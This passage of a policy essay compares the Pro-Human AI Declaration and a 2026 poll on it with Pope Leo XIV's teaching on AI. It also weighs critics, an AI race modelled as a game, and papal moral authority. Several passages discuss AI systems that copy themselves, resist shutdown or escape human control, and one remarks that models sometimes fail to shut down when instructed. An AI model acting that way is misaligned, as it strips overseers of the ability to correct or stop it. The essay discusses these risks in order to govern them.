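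Under the principle on legal personhood, governments must not grant it to AI systems, and developers should not design systems that deserve it. The second part implies that an AI could deserve personhood. This restriction makes sense as a precaution, because a being with rights would have a claim against anyone who wanted to switch it off. Pope Leo also opposes legal status for machines, as the Associated Press reported from the October meeting.

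Developer liability would probably change companies' behaviour most directly. Those who build or deploy AI would be legally responsible for defects, false claims about capabilities and inadequate safety controls, and deadlines for lawsuits would allow for harms that take years to appear. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to slow down even if no regulator has foreseen the danger.

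### What the February 2026 poll can show

FLI and the pollster Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely US voters from web panels about the principles on 19–20 February 2026. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements and rated their agreement with individual principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

| Question | Pro-human position | Opposing position |
|---|---|---|
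| Overall vision for AI (pair) | 80% | 10% |
| AI under human control, or more independence for speed and scale (pair) | 77% | 11% |
| Protection of children and relationships, or AI companions without strict limits (pair) | 73% | 15% |
| Company responsibility for harms, or light oversight (pair) | 72% | 15% |
| Preventing AI monopolies, or accepting concentration (pair) | 69% | 16% |
| Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support (agree or disagree) | 69% | 9% |

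The pro-human vision was the choice of 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters. The poll's margin of error is ±4.7 points, compared with about ±3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The weighting therefore left the poll roughly as precise as a random sample of 435 people (0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.047)² ≈ 435), though that hardly matters when the gap is 70 points.

Paired options have an advantage over agree-or-disagree questions because some people will agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable, and with a pair they have to reject one option. The poll is decent evidence that, between these two directions, most American voters prefer more human control and accountability.

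But each side of the main pair combines several positions. The first statement includes humans in charge, protection for children, privacy, limits on concentrated power and accountable companies. The second includes speed, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and real-world testing, and letting markets decide. A voter who wants humans in charge *and* few rules could not choose a statement that matched both views. Neither summary mentions possible downsides of the pro-human option, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead, and support could drop a good deal once people hear about them. The superintelligence question did not use a pair, so it lacks even the protection that pairs give, and about 22% of respondents took neither side.

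The poll also doesn't measure how much voters care. Someone can prefer strict rules on AI and still vote on the price of petrol.

### "Human-centred" and "humanist" AI

"Human-centred AI" is a broader term, usually for design that starts from the needs of the people who will use or live with a system. It does not by itself limit how powerful the system may become, so a superintelligence could be human-centred if it served its users well. When 24 Chasa translated Tegmark's phrase as a path "placing the human at the centre", it therefore left out the limit on AI's power, which is the part of his programme that the industry would find hardest to accept.

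"Humanist superintelligence" is Microsoft's term. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the company began pursuing superintelligence once its deal with OpenAI no longer held it back. TelecomTalk reproduced a passage from a November 2025 blog post in which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, put human-centrism before faster innovation and wrote that "the order is key". In the same post, also quoted in Business Chief's *Inside CEO Mustafa Suleyman’s Vision for Microsoft AI*, he described systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific".

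Suleyman has also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. This may be less contradictory than it looks, because a system that beats every doctor at diagnosis but can do little else would fall well short of superintelligence. Signatories also have plenty of room for interpretation, since the Future of Life Institute's PDF of the declaration commits them only to "the spirit" of the principles.

The two positions differ most over who decides when to stop. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman promised not to continue with a system that could "run away from us". Microsoft would make that judgement about its own product while competing with companies that had made no such promise. The declaration would require scientists and the public to be satisfied before anyone started.

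### Three hard cases

A brain implant that uses AI to turn a paralysed woman's intended movements into text is plainly pro-human because it amplifies what she can do, provided that nobody exploits the data from her brain (the principle on psychological privacy covers this). The declaration gives no clear answer on whether one healthy lawyer may choose an implant to think faster with AI. In the preamble, FLI criticises an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and the PDF links to Altman's "The Merge", apparently as an example. But FLI wrote the preamble itself, and none of the 33 principles forbids voluntary enhancement. The closest is the one against limiting humanity's future options, which might apply if lawyers could no longer find work without the implant.

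An AI companion for a lonely widower is difficult for a different reason. The signatories don't want AI to supplant family and friends, but he may have none. They also oppose addiction or compulsive use through "attachment formation", yet people would probably grow attached to any successful companion. The signatories would probably accept one that regularly reminds him it is a machine and encourages him to join a club, but not one that acts hurt when he logs off. The poll doesn't help much, because the statement that 73% chose combined worries about replacing relationships with extra protection for children.

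The third case is an AI scientist that outperforms every human researcher but has a working off-switch. It would meet the off-switch principle but could still fail others. If human scientists can't follow its reasoning, they lack the capacity to understand and guide it. If its field is AI research, it might start improving itself, which the signatories want to rule out by design. According to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that Claude can already write and improve its own code, so this principle may soon conflict with ordinary industry practice, if it doesn't already. An AI that designs batteries and explains its designs would be fine. A general researcher that excels in every field would come close to superintelligence, a word the declaration never defines, and an off-switch would not be enough.

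The definition works better for dangerous and deceptive systems than for systems that adults willingly use. This weakness matters less for Tegmark's purpose because his appeal is mainly about machines that nobody can overrule.

### Whether the path is still open

A pro-human path is useful to the Vatican only if competition still allows companies to take it. The argument that it doesn't can be put as a simple game in which two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. Each company's outcomes, from best to worst, are racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other company does, so both race, even though both would have preferred that neither did. This outcome is even harder to avoid with a dozen companies and two rival superpowers.

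Some evidence supports this picture. At the presentation of Leo's encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah described commercial and geopolitical pressures that often conflict with the right decision, as 24notícias' *Cofundador de laboratório de IA reconhece pressões antiéticas* reported. FLI's own history is awkward too. Its 2023 letter calling for a pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn, but no pause followed. Musk signed the letter and then founded xAI.

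People can together create a situation that none of them chose and none can end alone, as drivers do in a traffic jam. The common reply that people make AI and can therefore govern it is therefore not enough to answer the game. Benanti made this reply on 30 October, and Leo told the scientists that AI's future is "not pre-determined". The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, a labour federation, added a note to the declaration refusing to concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

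Pisano's call for laws, treaties and public policies is a more useful reply, because such rules change the incentives to race. If a company that races faces ruinous lawsuits, or a treaty lets each side check what the other is doing, racing may no longer be the better choice. She also told Vatican News, in *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*, that the dialogue with the Vatican matters because it widens the debate beyond developers and governments. The race could end, but governments would have to pass the laws, and they are also racing each other.

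Aguirre questions the ranking of outcomes. By Richardson's account, he argued in New Orleans that AI under human control may give its owner power, but superintelligence tends to absorb power. If he is right, a company doesn't benefit from racing alone, because it loses control along with everyone else. Both companies should then prefer that both hold back, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is much easier to solve than the first game. A respected outsider might help by making each side more confident about the other. But the solution depends on what the racers believe. Musk expects humans to lose control and races anyway, because he thinks the result will probably be good.

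When FLI launched the declaration, Tegmark told AFP that it was the first time a broad coalition had endorsed "a very clear alternative". At the Vatican, Pisano and Marcus similarly complained that too many people think the present path is the only one. This belief can be self-fulfilling, because people don't negotiate over something they consider unstoppable. Several company leaders have recently proposed joint limits on development, which suggests they think limits might work.

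The game shows that one company probably can't leave the race safely on its own, which is a much weaker claim than that the race is inevitable. The pro-human path is open in the sense Tegmark's argument requires, but rivals would have to agree to take it, and FLI has not yet shown how to get them to agree.

### Criticism of the declaration

Even friendly signatories find parts of the text vague. Project Liberty Institute wrote in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The conditions for superintelligence are vaguer still, because the signatories don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how anyone would measure public support. A government could therefore declare the conditions met almost at once or never. Weingarten answers that a movement has to "start with a statement of principles" and then force governments to act.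 That is reasonable for a coalition in March 2026, but less helpful to a Vatican commission looking for concrete policies, particularly when Benanti says that everyone has agreed on principles for years.

Critics worry more about the harm that delay would do. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring asks what groups sceptical of rapid AI deployment mean by calling themselves pro-human, though he doesn't name FLI. He argues that the most pro-human societies adopted new tools, such as the printing press and antibiotics, and governed them wisely. He thinks delay would mean later cancer diagnoses, fewer good tutors for poor children and less influence over global standards.

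Most of Siefring's examples are tools that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wants. FLI's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* reports that Aguirre praised AI for drug development, cancer treatment and education in New Orleans, and that Javorsky has written an essay, *AI vs. Cancer*, on how AI could do more against the disease than it does on its present course. Some drawbacks would remain, since testing chatbots before release takes time. But Siefring never mentions superintelligence, where the disagreement is sharpest.

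A rough calculation shows that this disagreement depends on how likely each side thinks AI is to kill everyone. Suppose, very generously to the critics, that superintelligence would end all death the day it arrived. About 60 million of the world's some 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 0.7% of humanity would die during a year's delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who believes Musk's old figure of 20% could easily think that a year of safety work would do this, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% could not.

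Joe Allen, a signatory from the advocacy group Humans First, told CNBC that the coalition behind the declaration ranges from reasonable techno-optimists to people who are almost Luddites, according to a translation in Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*. He called AI a fundamentally anti-human technology. Tegmark, who helped coordinate the declaration, told AFP that AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish". The text allows both men to sign for their own reasons.

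This is less of a problem for the prohibitions. People who disagree about nearly everything can oppose legal personhood for AI, just as Allen thinks they would all object to poison in the water supply. The positive principles will be harder to agree on. Conservative broadcasters and the Progressive Democrats of America both support "Shared Prosperity", but one group or the other would probably withdraw its support once someone proposed a tax to pay for it.

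## What the Vatican teaches about AI, and where Tegmark differs

If the Vatican led strongly on AI, it would promote Pope Leo's teaching, which differs in places from the programme of Tegmark's institute. The two sides agree on most practical questions but differ on superintelligence, which is Tegmark's greatest worry and which Leo's encyclical does not mention.

### The encyclical on AI

Much of *Magnifica humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is not about AI. The first two chapters cover Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of thought on work, property and government, which Leo XIII began with an encyclical in 1891. Leo XIV applies some of this teaching to technology. He counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among the goods that should benefit everyone, and he says that private property always comes second to that purpose.

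Leo XIV does something similar with subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should not take over what families, towns and associations can do for themselves. Earlier popes applied it mainly to the state. In paragraph 71, he writes that the highest level in digital life is the big technology companies, because they decide who gets access, what people see and what economic opportunities they have. He wants independent checks on these companies, openness about algorithms and a way for people to appeal. He also wants states and international bodies to make sure that a "handful of actors" cannot settle these matters alone.

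He turns to AI itself in the third chapter. In paragraph 98, he writes that current systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers don't design every detail but set up a framework in which the intelligence "grows". Even the developers therefore have a limited understanding of how their systems work, and any statement about AI may soon be out of date. In his long commentary *RTMH*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the encyclical but ranks this among its best statements.

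Most of the criticism concerns the next paragraph, 99, in which Leo warns against equating AI with human intelligence. He thinks AI systems merely imitate some functions of that intelligence, though often with more speed and computing power than people have. He says they have no body, no experiences, no joy or pain and no moral conscience. They do not understand what they produce, because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. When a machine learns, he says, it adapts statistically to data and feedback, which can work very well but involves no inner growth.

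The Vatican had made this point before. More than a year earlier, Andrea Tornielli wrote in the Vatican's newspaper that the name "artificial intelligence" is misleading, because the machine performs tasks and does not think (Tornielli 2025, *AI*). Lubov (2025), in *Pope Leo*, quotes a message from the first weeks of Leo's papacy in which he called AI above all a tool and said that access to data is not intelligence. Real intelligence, he wrote, "involves the person's openness to the ultimate questions of life". This is a much richer definition than the one AI researchers use, roughly the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, and the difference explains much of the quarrel over paragraph 99.

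In paragraph 106 Leo asks for a slower pace, and in 107 he connects this with the values developers give to AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes paragraph 107 in full in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* and calls it "good stuff". In that paragraph, Leo argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values, since their moral outlook would become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks. He also wants politics to be able to slow things down, so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

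This is a good argument, but it is about a different problem from Tegmark's. Leo objects that even if developers succeed in giving AI the values they have chosen, nobody else will have had a say. Tegmark and Russell fear that the developers will fail, and that a very powerful system might then pursue something nobody chose. A slower pace would help with both problems. If citizens' assemblies agreed on a set of values, that would mostly answer Leo's objection, but engineers might still have no reliable way to put those values into a machine.

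The call to "disarm" AI, the phrase in paragraph 110 that drew most attention, is only partly about weapons. Leo explains, in a passage quoted by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, that he wants to free AI from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he calls an economic and cognitive phenomenon as well as a military one. So the phrase also covers companies racing for market share. Leo used it again at the presentation on 25 May, where he said that AI must be free of ways of thinking that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). This is close to FLI's case against the "race to replace", although a company that wanted to disarm might not know what it would have to stop doing.

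In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo discusses transhumanism, the hope of using technology to lift people beyond their natural limits, and posthumanism, the hope for successors who are no longer human in the present sense. In paragraph 126, he insists that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. According to the Dicastery, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, said at the presentation that limitation is part of what a person is and not a defect to eliminate. He added that Christians also hope to transcend themselves, towards the humanity that God dreamed of.

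Altman's merge with machines would presumably fail this test. A brain implant for a healthy lawyer, which the Pro-Human AI Declaration leaves undecided, might fail it too. FLI mostly wants people to stay in control of AI, but Leo also has a view of what people should want to become.

### The five considerations of 30 October

Leo XIV drew on the encyclical throughout his address to Tegmark's group. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* gives the headings of the five considerations in English, and the Italian text of the address includes the reasoning behind them.

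1. AI's future is "not pre-determined". People develop this technology, so they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, when necessary, refusing particular uses. Those who see only a race to win may forget the people it leaves behind. A reliable system that serves people is worth more, Leo said, than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.
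2. Machines are "tools, not persons". Giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm facing a "faceless entity".
3. People must never delegate certain decisions. Human beings always have to keep "effective, informed and responsible" oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Here Leo also encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
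4. Intelligent technologies must serve the common good. In practice this means sharing the benefits, such as medical care and knowledge, especially with those who need them most.
5. The world already knows many of the right ethical principles and now needs institutions that can put them into practice, particularly international ones. Leo called this perhaps the most urgent challenge.

The English and Italian versions differ on one example in the third consideration. The English has a person "placed on a target list", which suggests an army choosing whom to kill, while the Italian has a list of suspects, which suggests the police. His principle covers both cases, since one concerns life and the other freedom.

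Leo was fairly specific about what the institutions in the fifth consideration should do. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* quotes him asking for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. He wanted people to be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and get a remedy for any harm. He did not say who should set up these institutions or what powers they should have over a company that refused to cooperate.

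Of the five considerations, the remark about reliable and powerful systems comes closest to his guests' main worry. But it only compares the value of the two kinds of system, so a developer could agree that the reliable kind is worth more and still keep building the powerful kind. None of the five is about extinction, though Russell warned the same day that everyone could die.

### A comparison with the Pro-Human AI Declaration

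Leo's positions in the encyclical and the October address line up with those of the declaration's signatories as follows.

| Subject | Pope Leo | The declaration's signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human oversight of every decision about life, freedom or force | People choose what to delegate and can overrule any system |
| Legal personhood for AI | Opposed | Opposed, and nobody should build AI that deserves it |
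| Concentrated power | No "handful of actors" deciding alone | No monopolies, and democratic support for major changes |
| Harm caused by AI | Clear accountability and remedies | Legal liability, with criminal penalties for some executives |
| Whether AI can outthink people | Faster at computation, but without understanding | Superintelligence is a real enough prospect to need a ban |
| AI that escapes control | Little discussion | No designs that copy themselves or resist shutdown |
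| Building superintelligence | No stated position | Prohibited until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

Leo is stricter about human control in one respect. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lets people delegate any decision they can take back, whereas Leo rules out some kinds of delegation even when people choose them freely. Suppose a court let an AI sentence prisoners, under a judge who could overrule it but almost never did. This might satisfy the declaration, but it seems unlikely to satisfy Leo, who wants oversight to be effective. In fields such as advertising or software, the signatories ask for more than he does, because their rules on control apply to every AI system.

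The two sides oppose legal personhood for AI for partly different reasons. Both worry that companies will blame the machine. The signatories say that AI must not become a "liability shield", and Leo expresses the same concern with the phrase "faceless entity". The signatories also want a rule against building systems that *deserve* personhood, but if Leo is right about machines, no such system is possible.

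Leo goes further on economic power than FLI's coalition could comfortably endorse. The signatories want AI's benefits to be shared broadly, whereas Leo treats the algorithms and data themselves as goods that should serve everyone. He is also more concerned with people outside rich countries. In paragraph 81 he calls the treatment of migrants a "litmus test" for social justice, a view that Steve Bannon, one of the declaration's best-known signatories, is unlikely to accept.

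The declaration contains no principle on international institutions, perhaps because its coalition is largely American. Leo considers such institutions the most urgent need. FLI may have something to learn from him here, because the kind of institution he has asked for could enforce the limits on the AI race that FLI has described in some detail.

Leo probably left out a prohibition on superintelligence deliberately. In September 2025, Tegmark signed *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, a request for Leo's leadership that includes almost the same conditional ban on superintelligence as the declaration. Leo shares the appeal's positions on personhood and on life-and-death decisions, and he or his advisers presumably knew about the proposed ban. Eight months later, he published an encyclical without it.

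### What the Vatican has said about superhuman AI

Leo's predecessor had approved a text that deals with superhuman AI more directly. *Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a note on artificial and human intelligence by the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture. Its paragraph 104, which Willison (2025) reproduces, mentions that some scientists and futurists are optimistic about artificial general intelligence and that some people even speculate about superhuman capabilities. It also says that humanity is, in some cases, "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines.

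That sounds like the start of Tegmark's argument, but *Antiqua et Nova* turns next to the concern that people who have drifted away from God may look to AI for meaning. Paragraph 105 opens with the presumption of putting an artifact in God's place. The document treats general AI mainly as a temptation to idolatry, which could exist even if the machine were easy to switch off.

The Vatican also says that the fear of an "existential risk" to humanity, common among AI researchers, deserves serious attention. But it raises this fear while discussing autonomous weapons, where the danger starts with people who want to destroy each other, and its main worry is what people will do with AI. USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document* quotes a similar passage, in which the Vatican calls AI's future capabilities unpredictable but finds the clearest warnings in humanity's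 past atrocities.

Pope Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025. It has less authority than an encyclical, but Leo has not withdrawn it, so anyone at the Vatican who wants to speak about existential risk can still cite it as an official text.

Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI and moderated Tegmark's session in October, has gone further when speaking for himself. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) quotes him saying that nobody should permit the development of superintelligence "without sufficient oversight". This is still weaker than the declaration, since a competent regulator might satisfy Benanti.

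In remarks reported by August 2026 in TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, Leo himself said that the speed of AI innovation makes people ask whether they will be able to control these machines in future, and he wondered whether man risks becoming a victim of his own inventions. He then turned to the present, when people already entrust decisions about human life to machines and states struggle to control large companies. Here too he seems to treat loss of control as a serious question but not the central one.

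### The critics

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, complained that parts of the encyclical read like a paper on AI ethics from 2022, with too much about algorithmic bias and water use. It credited Leo with good sense on autonomous weapons and on private companies making decisions for everyone, but accused him of failing to take "truly transformative AI seriously". Its best example is his treatment of jobs. Leo recommends retraining, which may help when one industry shrinks but offers little if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for. He also mentions new forms of taxation but gives no specifics.

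Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, was milder. He told Hayden Field of The Verge that he was glad Leo criticised the companies and thought he should have criticised them more. According to *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled* (Field, 2026), he also wished Leo had taken the possibility of general AI and superintelligence more seriously.

Mowshowitz and Häggström trace the omission to paragraph 99. Mowshowitz objects that Leo asserts the paragraph's claims without much argument, and that by treating AI as permanently a mere tool, he avoids having to discuss existential risk. Häggström similarly thinks that someone who denies machines real intelligence can easily assume they will never challenge humanity's position. He thinks readers will take silence on the subject to mean that the danger is too remote or speculative to bother with.

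I expect this explanation is at most half right. *Antiqua et nova* denies just as firmly that AI thinks, yet it discusses general AI and a threat to humanity's survival. Leo may simply have preferred to write about people whom AI is already harming.

Häggström also sees a tension, though not quite a contradiction, between paragraphs 98 and 99. If scientists do not know what the internal representations of these systems are, it is odd to be so certain that the systems understand nothing. A physicalist, who thinks the mind is entirely physical, would have trouble defending both paragraphs. If a machine can't understand because it consists of simple mathematical operations, then a brain shouldn't be able to understand either, since it consists of atoms. Häggström grants that a pope can avoid this problem because he believes that people also have souls. He thinks Leo is wrong about this but finds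 the position coherent.

Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who helped present the encyclical, apparently also has doubts about paragraph 99, though it is less clear how openly he expressed them. Mowshowitz says that Olah endorsed the document and pointed out that its central claim is wrong, while Häggström describes only a hint in an otherwise extremely polite speech. Olah's opinion carries some weight because he leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. He also has a commercial interest in those models, although it isn't obvious that Anthropic would gain from telling the pope that they might have minds.

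Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, was much ruder. In posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the encyclical's "axiomatic denial of AI cognition" a way of dodging the main challenge. He described the text as standard academic criticism of AI with "tegmark/FLI talking points sprinkled incoherently on top". The writer Matthew Yglesias replied that the Church had denied machines real thought long before Western academics did. Ball is right that Leo shares several positions with FLI, but whether they are consistent with paragraph 99 needs closer examination.

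Häggström also reports what he considers overwhelming evidence that an AI model, most likely Anthropic's Claude, wrote large parts of the encyclical. This would be embarrassing, because the encyclical warns against relying too much on machines. But it would not change what the Vatican teaches, since a pope makes a text his own by signing it.

Acemoglu criticises Leo from another direction. He agrees that machine and human intelligence are fundamentally different, but thinks Leo should have drawn the practical conclusion. Acemoglu blames the whole industry's approach of imitating people and automating their tasks. He would rather see AI that does what people can't, such as diagnostic tools for electricians or tools that help nurses interpret symptoms. His position is very close to FLI's contrast between tools and replacements. He also wants policies to bring this about, including antitrust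 enforcement, regulation of autonomous weapons and public investment, whereas Leo offers mostly moral exhortation.

### The defence that it is a document about people

Leo's defenders say the critics wanted a different kind of document. Sister Susan Francois, a leader of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, told Field that the text is "not about AI" but about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, compared it to a compass and said she expects elected leaders to deal with general AI. FLI's own Brian Boyd called the document "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching ...".

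Leo describes his own role similarly. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, he said at the presentation that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace the experts. In a passage of the encyclical quoted by 24 Chasa, he writes that on many concrete questions the Church does not claim to offer a final opinion and encourages honest debate among experts.

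This is a good answer to Acemoglu, because popes are not legislators and a detailed plan for antitrust enforcement would be out of date within a few years. It also gives Boyd's employer an obvious next step, which is to suggest specific instructions to the Vatican.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about superintelligence. A document about protecting people should not treat the possible death of everyone as a technical detail. Leo could have written that many of the people building superintelligence think it might kill everyone, and that nobody has the right to take such a risk on behalf of others. He could have done so without predicting when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. Popes often make moral judgements of this kind, and this one would have fitted beside his complaint about a handful of actors.

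His modesty about expert questions is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 99. Whether a machine understands a legal contract or a medical scan is partly a question for the scientists whose debate he wants to encourage, unlike whether it has a soul, which is a matter for theology.

### Can a machine that only imitates thought escape human control?

For humans to lose control of an AI, it would have to choose actions that work and people would have to be unable to stop it, but it would not need a body, friendships or an inner life. A chess program beats every human player without feeling anything or knowing what a king is. A computer worm understands even less, and it can spread faster than people can remove it. Leo's remark that AI's power is tied to data processing is little comfort, because bank transfers, power grids and military orders depend on data processing too.

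The difficulty is his claim that AI systems do not understand what they produce. He could mean that they lack a practical grasp of the world and will keep failing at tasks that require one. Paragraph 99 would then be a prediction about performance, and each new task AI masters would be evidence against it. If the prediction were right, a takeover would also be unlikely, since a machine without any practical grasp of the world could not plan one.

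Or Leo could mean understanding in a richer sense, which involves emotion, relationships and a spiritual life. This reading fits his words better, because he says AI lacks these things and he earlier defines intelligence as openness to life's ultimate questions. On this reading, paragraph 99 puts no limit on what AI can do, and a machine could outwit every general and banker without being intelligent in Leo's sense.

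So Leo can warn of loss of control without contradicting himself, and he even has an extra reason to do so. It seems reckless to give a system much power if it may surpass people in the skills it needs to achieve its goals, it cannot judge good and evil, and even its makers have only a limited understanding of how it works. Leo asserts the last two conditions in paragraphs 98 and 99. He does not assert the first, but he accepts part of it when he says that AI often exceeds human speed and computing capacity.

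His word "tool" is more problematic. A guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, calls a nuclear weapon an instrument rather than an agent because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. An AI that did these things would not be a person in Leo's eyes, but it would not be an ordinary tool either, because ordinary tools do not resist their users. The phrase "tools, not persons" leaves out this third kind of thing, which is the kind Tegmark fears.

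Tegmark also uses the word "tool" differently. When he said in 2025 that he wanted AI to be "our tool, not our master", he was making a demand that developers could violate. Leo says that machines *are* tools. If that describes every possible machine by nature, no law is needed to keep it true, and people who hear it may conclude that there is no problem left to solve.

I doubt Leo means it so strongly, since he has himself asked whether people will be able to control these machines. At the presentation, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, also spoke of using powerful tools "without allowing ourselves to be dominated by them", as the Dicastery reported, which suggests he thinks tools can dominate people. The Vatican seems to call AI a tool mainly to deny it rights, and Tegmark would agree with that.

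Leo's teaching already deals well with a gradual handover, because he says which decisions people must keep. It is much less useful against a system that takes control without anyone's agreement. He could fill this gap without withdrawing anything in paragraph 99, by saying that a machine without a conscience may still become too capable for people to stop, and that nobody should build one until they know how to stop it.

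## Whether the Vatican has moral authority on AI

Leo could close the gap in his teaching with a sentence or two, but that would help Tegmark's cause only if people took the addition seriously because it came from a pope. Philosophers distinguish *de facto* authority, which people actually accept, from *legitimate* authority, which they have good reason to accept. People may listen to a fraud, for example, and overlook an honest person who deserves to be heard. Surveys can roughly measure whether people listen to the pope on AI, but deciding whether they should requires argument.

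### Expertise, legal power and popularity

An engineer at an AI company may know better than anyone how often a model fails to shut down when instructed, but that expertise doesn't settle how much risk the company may impose on people who never agreed to it. A regulator with legal power can close the company's laboratory without convincing anybody. The pope rules Vatican City and governs the Church under its own law, but he has no legal power over OpenAI.

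Popularity is different from moral authority. Verasight's *How Americans view Pope Leo XIV's role in politics* (2026) reports that 48% of 2,000 American adults had a favourable opinion of Leo and about 15% an unfavourable one, but 75% said that if he votes, he should not make his vote public. Many people evidently like the pope but don't want his guidance on everything.

Moral authority becomes moral leadership only when someone uses it. A retired judge whom a whole town respects has moral authority, but she isn't leading anyone until she asks the town to do something. At an audience in June 2026, Leo called a Vatican gathering the first step in "renewing and reimagining moral leadership", as Posner (2026) reports in *At the Vatican, Global Leaders Grapple With AI's Moral Stakes*. Since he spoke of renewing it, he seems to agree with Tegmark that the world lacks moral leadership.

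### Taking a moral judgement on trust

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when authority is legitimate, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that people should normally accept an authority if following its directions, rather than their own judgment, helps them better do what they already have reason to do. A patient who wants to recover, for example, will probably take a better dose if she follows her doctor than if she works it out herself. She also shouldn't average the doctor's figure with her own guess, since she would lose most of the benefit. Raz concluded that a legitimate authority's direction replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, instead of counting as one more reason to weigh.

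On this account, authority depends on the subject and on the listener. The doctor has no authority over the patient's choice of car, and has less over a patient who is a pharmacologist. Leo might similarly have authority on what a company owes the workers it replaces, but none on whether a particular safety test works. Raz was mainly interested in authorities that issue binding directions, such as governments. His account therefore fits a pope speaking to Catholics better than one speaking to non-Catholics, who can only treat what he says as advice.

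Many philosophers doubt that people should accept moral judgements on anyone's word. Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her. Eleanor may even know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand *why*, so she would struggle to explain it to her children or to work out whether eggs and leather are wrong too. Hills thinks people should aim for this kind of understanding, which lets them draw their own conclusions in new cases. AI produces new cases every month, and an engineer who rejected superintelligence only because the pope did would not know what to think about an AI scientist with a working off-switch.

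Sarah McGrath, whose "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009) examines why it seems odd to defer to others about morality, has also pointed out that supposed moral experts are hard to check. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but a listener who wants to test a pope's moral judgement mostly has to compare it with her own. If she trusts her own judgement enough to do that, it's unclear why she needs his.

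These are good objections to believing something *just because* the pope said it. They count much less against taking him seriously, which may only mean noticing a question one had ignored or rechecking one's reasons because a thoughtful person disagrees. Tegmark needs only this weaker kind of authority. Hills's argument also suggests that Leo should use it to give reasons people can apply without him.

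### One warning from three speakers

Suppose a listener hears the same warning from the head of an AI company, from a campaigner like Tegmark and from Leo: "This kind of AI could escape human control, and it would be wrong to build it." The warning makes a factual claim and a moral one, and the speaker's identity should affect each differently.

For the factual claim, the listener should ask how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. In symbols,

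odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if real) ÷ P(warning if not real).

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. With some invented figures for the speakers, she should end up here:

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company head who loses business by warning | 50% | 10% | 36% |
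| Company head who gains publicity by warning | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Campaigner against the technology | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Pope relying on advisers | 60% | 40% | 14% |

The campaigner's warning barely changes her estimate because she expected him to give it anyway, though he could still convince her with evidence she can check for herself. The pope's warning changes her estimate slightly more in this example, but only if she hasn't already heard from his advisers. If she has, he is repeating evidence she has already counted.

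On the moral claim, though, Leo has less at stake than the company head or the campaigner. The company head has an obvious reason to believe that building the system is permissible, and if she says it is wrong, people will ask why she is still building it. The campaigner doesn't have that problem, but he has committed his career to one answer. Leo also leads an institution with a long tradition of thinking about what people may do to each other. His warning should make listeners think harder about whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives, but it should hardly change their view of what AI can do.

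Tegmark follows this division of labour in his press statement, perhaps unintentionally, by quoting executives for the prediction and turning to the Vatican for moral leadership.

### Grounds for the Vatican's standing

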